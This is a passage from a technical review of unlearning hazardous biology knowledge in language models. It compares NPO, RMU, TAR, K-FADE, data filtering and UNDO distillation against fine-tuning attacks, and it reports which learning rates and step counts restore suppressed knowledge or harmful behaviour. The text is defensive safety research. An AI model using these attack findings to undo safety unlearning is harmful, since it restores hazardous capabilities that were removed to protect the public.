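The gap between NPO and NPO with SAM at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is too small to be meaningful. All the step counts look like averages of multiples of ten, so the researchers may have scored the model every ten steps. An average of 43 would then mean that two runs passed at step 40 and one at step 50. Models trained with SAM also took longer to relearn than those trained with plain NPO at the other rates, by 7 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 17 at $3\times10^{-5}$, so SAM probably helps a little. Fan and colleagues found a larger benefit, but they tested only one attack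 setting for each amount of data.

The 60 percent target complicates the comparison because the undefended model started at 48.2 percent. A model that passes the target has learned something from the attack data beyond what unlearning removed, perhaps new facts or just how to answer this kind of question. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5 percent for the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which suggests that the two groups scored the questions differently.

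TAR's result is also much worse than in its original paper, where biology accuracy averaged 35.2 percent after corrected attacks of 500 steps. TAR's simulated attacks used learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, so the attack at $3\times10^{-5}$ is within the range it trained against. Either the original attacks were weaker or the TAR model in the sweep was less resistant. The two experiments also used different versions of Llama 3.

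The sweep doesn't match the models on utility before the attack, so some may relearn more slowly only because they are more damaged. This is less of a problem for the main finding, that none of the unlearned models withstood the attack, because damage would make a model look more resistant.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose SpecDef, a defense that makes the loss so sharply curved that training at ordinary learning rates breaks the model. In the same sweep, SpecDef made every attack diverge within about ten steps, which they count as a success for the defender. But they also prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a method can undo it, using resources that grow in proportion to the model's size.

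### Why RMU held in one test and failed in another

Li, Wang and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$. In the sweep, an RMU model passed 60 percent in 40 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$. The two learning rates are too close to explain the difference by themselves.

The two tests used different base models and RMU models prepared in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their RMU model for 80 steps and then adjusted it to meet their utility requirement. A direct comparison would need the same released weights in both tests.

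The attack data also seems to have had very different effects. Li, Wang and colleagues split the WMDP biology papers in half, giving 12,226 documents to the defender and 12,227 to the attacker. Training on the attacker's half barely changed the undefended Zephyr's accuracy, which averaged 65.2 percent over the early checkpoints and was 65.4 percent after 125 steps. In the sweep, the attack raised the undefended Llama's accuracy from 48.2 to over 60 percent in 93 steps or fewer at every learning rate. Data that teaches an undefended model this quickly may also raise an unlearned model's accuracy more.

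Despite its low score, the RMU model may have lost more than 10 percent of its original utility by step 125. It scored 34.83 percent at that step, but its best score while keeping at least 90 percent of that utility was 34.24 percent. This inference assumes that both scores come from the same run.

Another study makes it unlikely that RMU resists relearning on Zephyr in general. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr that its developers had published, and nearly all of the biology accuracy returned. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 200 steps of eight examples each, or 1,600 examples, fewer than the 2,000 that Li, Wang and colleagues had used by step 125. The higher learning rate is the most obvious explanation for the different results, though the weights and the choice of documents also differed.

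### Unlearning precisely without gaining resistance

McKinney and colleagues were mainly testing a new method of their own, K-FADE, which changes the unlearning gradient in a way that should protect the retain set very well. Suppose an update moves the weights by $\delta$. The resulting change in the model's predictions on retain data, measured by KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is approximately

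$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian. The update that suppresses the forget data most for a given change on retain data is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

where $L_F$ is a loss that rises as the forgotten answers become less likely. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ shrinks the update wherever the retain predictions are sensitive. If $G$ is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the gradient is equally large along both, the update moves 100 times less along the first.

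The full matrix is too large to compute, so K-FADE treats each layer separately and approximates its part of $G$ from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It also adds a small constant to the diagonal before inverting, because some directions have almost no curvature and the update along them would otherwise become extremely large.

Eight such updates with K-FADE lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 64.3 to 30.1 percent, about as low as RMU and ELM did. K-FADE changed the model's behavior on 30,000 ordinary instructions less than the other two methods, with an average KL divergence per token from the original model of 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

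Precision did not make the unlearning last. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on a small part of the WMDP forget set, on the harmless biology papers in its retain set, and on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. None of the methods resisted fine-tuning on related documents. Even fine-tuning on Wikitext restored the RMU and ELM models' original biology scores, although in *Beyond Forgetting* a small amount of Wikipedia text had failed to recover knowledge suppressed by representation misdirection. Perhaps 200 steps of full fine-tuning were enough to repair the disturbed activations.

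K-FADE resisted relearning best when the model was trained on Wikitext. A plausible reason is that Wikitext was also the retain set used to compute $G$ for the biology updates. K-FADE therefore changed the weights in directions that have little effect on predictions on Wikitext, so training on Wikitext should produce little gradient along them. Predictions on biology papers do depend on those directions, so training on the papers can still reverse the changes.

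K-FADE may be more useful to a company that keeps control of the weights. After a customer's fine-tuning, the company can add the original unlearning update again:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Adding the unlearning update back lowered biology accuracy again, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. This takes almost no extra computation, because the company has already computed the update. It can't help with an open-weight model, because users have no reason to add the update back.

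### Training for longer

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied only its length. They tested six defenses against harmful fine-tuning:

- Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations.
- VAA disturbs the weights instead and concentrates on the safety examples that the model handles worst.
- SAM unlearning applies NPO with SAM.
- Booster penalizes the fall in the harmful loss after one simulated harmful step, which to first order is a gradient norm penalty.
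- CTRAP trains the model to collapse after such a step.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that later harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The researchers applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked each model by training it with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in every run, they measured harmfulness and capability. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 1,000 prompts not used in the attack, and measured capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

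All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the count alone shows little. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, which defense a model had, or whether it had one at all, made almost no difference to its final score. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. The attack could also increase capability along with harmfulness. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest rate, and capability from 0.451 to 0.537.

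VAA was an exception on Zephyr, where harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. The defended model was much less capable than the undefended one before the attack (0.425 compared with 0.664), and its capability fell to 0.378 under the strongest attack. On Qwen3, the VAA model's harmfulness rose, but its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to random guessing. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack, because their attacks ran for only three epochs.

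The result for SAM unlearning needs particular caution because the version tested may be weaker than the original. Fan and colleagues designed the method to remove biology knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to remove harmful answers, and they distinguish their version from the WMDP model that Fan and colleagues released. They used harmful responses as the forget set and trained only small LoRA matrices in the attention layers. Hu and colleagues had found unlearning with LoRA especially easy to reverse. On Zephyr, the adapted version was already more harmful at release than the other defended models.

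The whole study also measures willingness to give harmful answers, which a model can lose without losing any knowledge. Its results are therefore better evidence of how long an attack test should be than of how well unlearning lasts. Each run used one seed, and the 600 capability questions had already been used in choosing the settings for four of the defenses. These limitations don't explain why protection faded on all four models.

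### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous text out of the pretraining data rather than changing gradients after training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included one of its strongly filtered models in their sweep. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the model's biology accuracy rose only from 40.8 to 47.6 percent in 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it passed 60 percent in about 126 steps, nearly twice as many as TAR needed.

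The filtered model had the highest score at release of any defended model in the table but was the slowest to relearn, so a low score at release is a poor guide to resistance.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of filtering. The filtered model has a different architecture from Llama and started from a different base. Its unfiltered counterpart hardly learned at all at learning rates below $10^{-5}$, so the attack at $10^{-5}$ was at the very bottom of the useful range. The sweep's table has no row for the unfiltered counterpart, so we can't tell from it how many of the 126 steps are due to filtering. In the query and key rescaling experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made a filtered model learn faster without changing its outputs, which is another reason not to treat the step count as a fixed property of filtering.

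Filtering the data before pretraining mostly adds the work of sorting it, but a developer who decides to filter afterwards has to retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also consider accurate filtering impractical at the scale of a modern pretraining set, because all of the data has to be labeled.

### Distilling into a fresh model

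Lee and colleagues try to get the relearning resistance of a model trained on filtered data without the labeling that filtering requires. They use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities.

The first experiment tested whether perfect outputs are enough to make a model resist relearning. A language model with 100 million weights was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and the goal was to remove the Korean. A second model, called the oracle, was trained only on the English. Two students were then trained to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost exactly.

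Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two, while the student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The researchers repeated every attack at several learning rates and compared the models at whichever rate recovered the most, so a poorly chosen rate can't explain the gap.

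Developers who need unlearning don't have an oracle to copy, so the researchers used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead. They made a model unlearn Korean or multiplication with GradDiff, RMU or a method that makes predictions on forget data as uniform as possible, then distilled it into a student with random weights. The student behaved like the unlearned teacher but relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The suppressed knowledge was still in the teacher's weights but hardly affected its outputs, so the student had little chance to pick it up.

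A distilled student can't be better than its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to lose. The uniform-prediction method left it with 80 and 1.3 percent. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also the least resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, in a method they call UNDO:

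$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the weights are damaged. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40 percent of each weight and adds 6 percent of a random one. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student on the teacher's outputs. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair, so the developer can choose how much extra training to do for more resistance.

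| Approach | Relearning speed | Data to label | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pretraining | That of a model that never saw the data, if the filter is perfect | All pretraining data | One full pretraining run |
| Unlearning, then distilling into random weights | Close to the filtered model in the best cases | Less than 0.01% of pretraining data | Roughly a full pretraining run |
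| UNDO at its strongest setting | Matches the filtered model on the small tasks | 0.01% of pretraining data | 60–80% of retraining |

These figures come from small models and artificial tasks in which either half of the pretraining data was Korean or the unwanted skill was easy to separate from the rest. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but they claim that it matches a model trained on perfectly filtered data only for the artificial tasks. Even 60 percent of the compute for a pretraining run is far more than any of the gradient methods use.

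Distillation can also do no more than remove the knowledge, so at best the student relearns it as slowly as a model that never saw the data. Some gradient methods are designed to make relearning slower still. A developer could in principle apply one to the distilled student, but the student would then need its own attack tests. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them unlearning the teacher first would add little cost.
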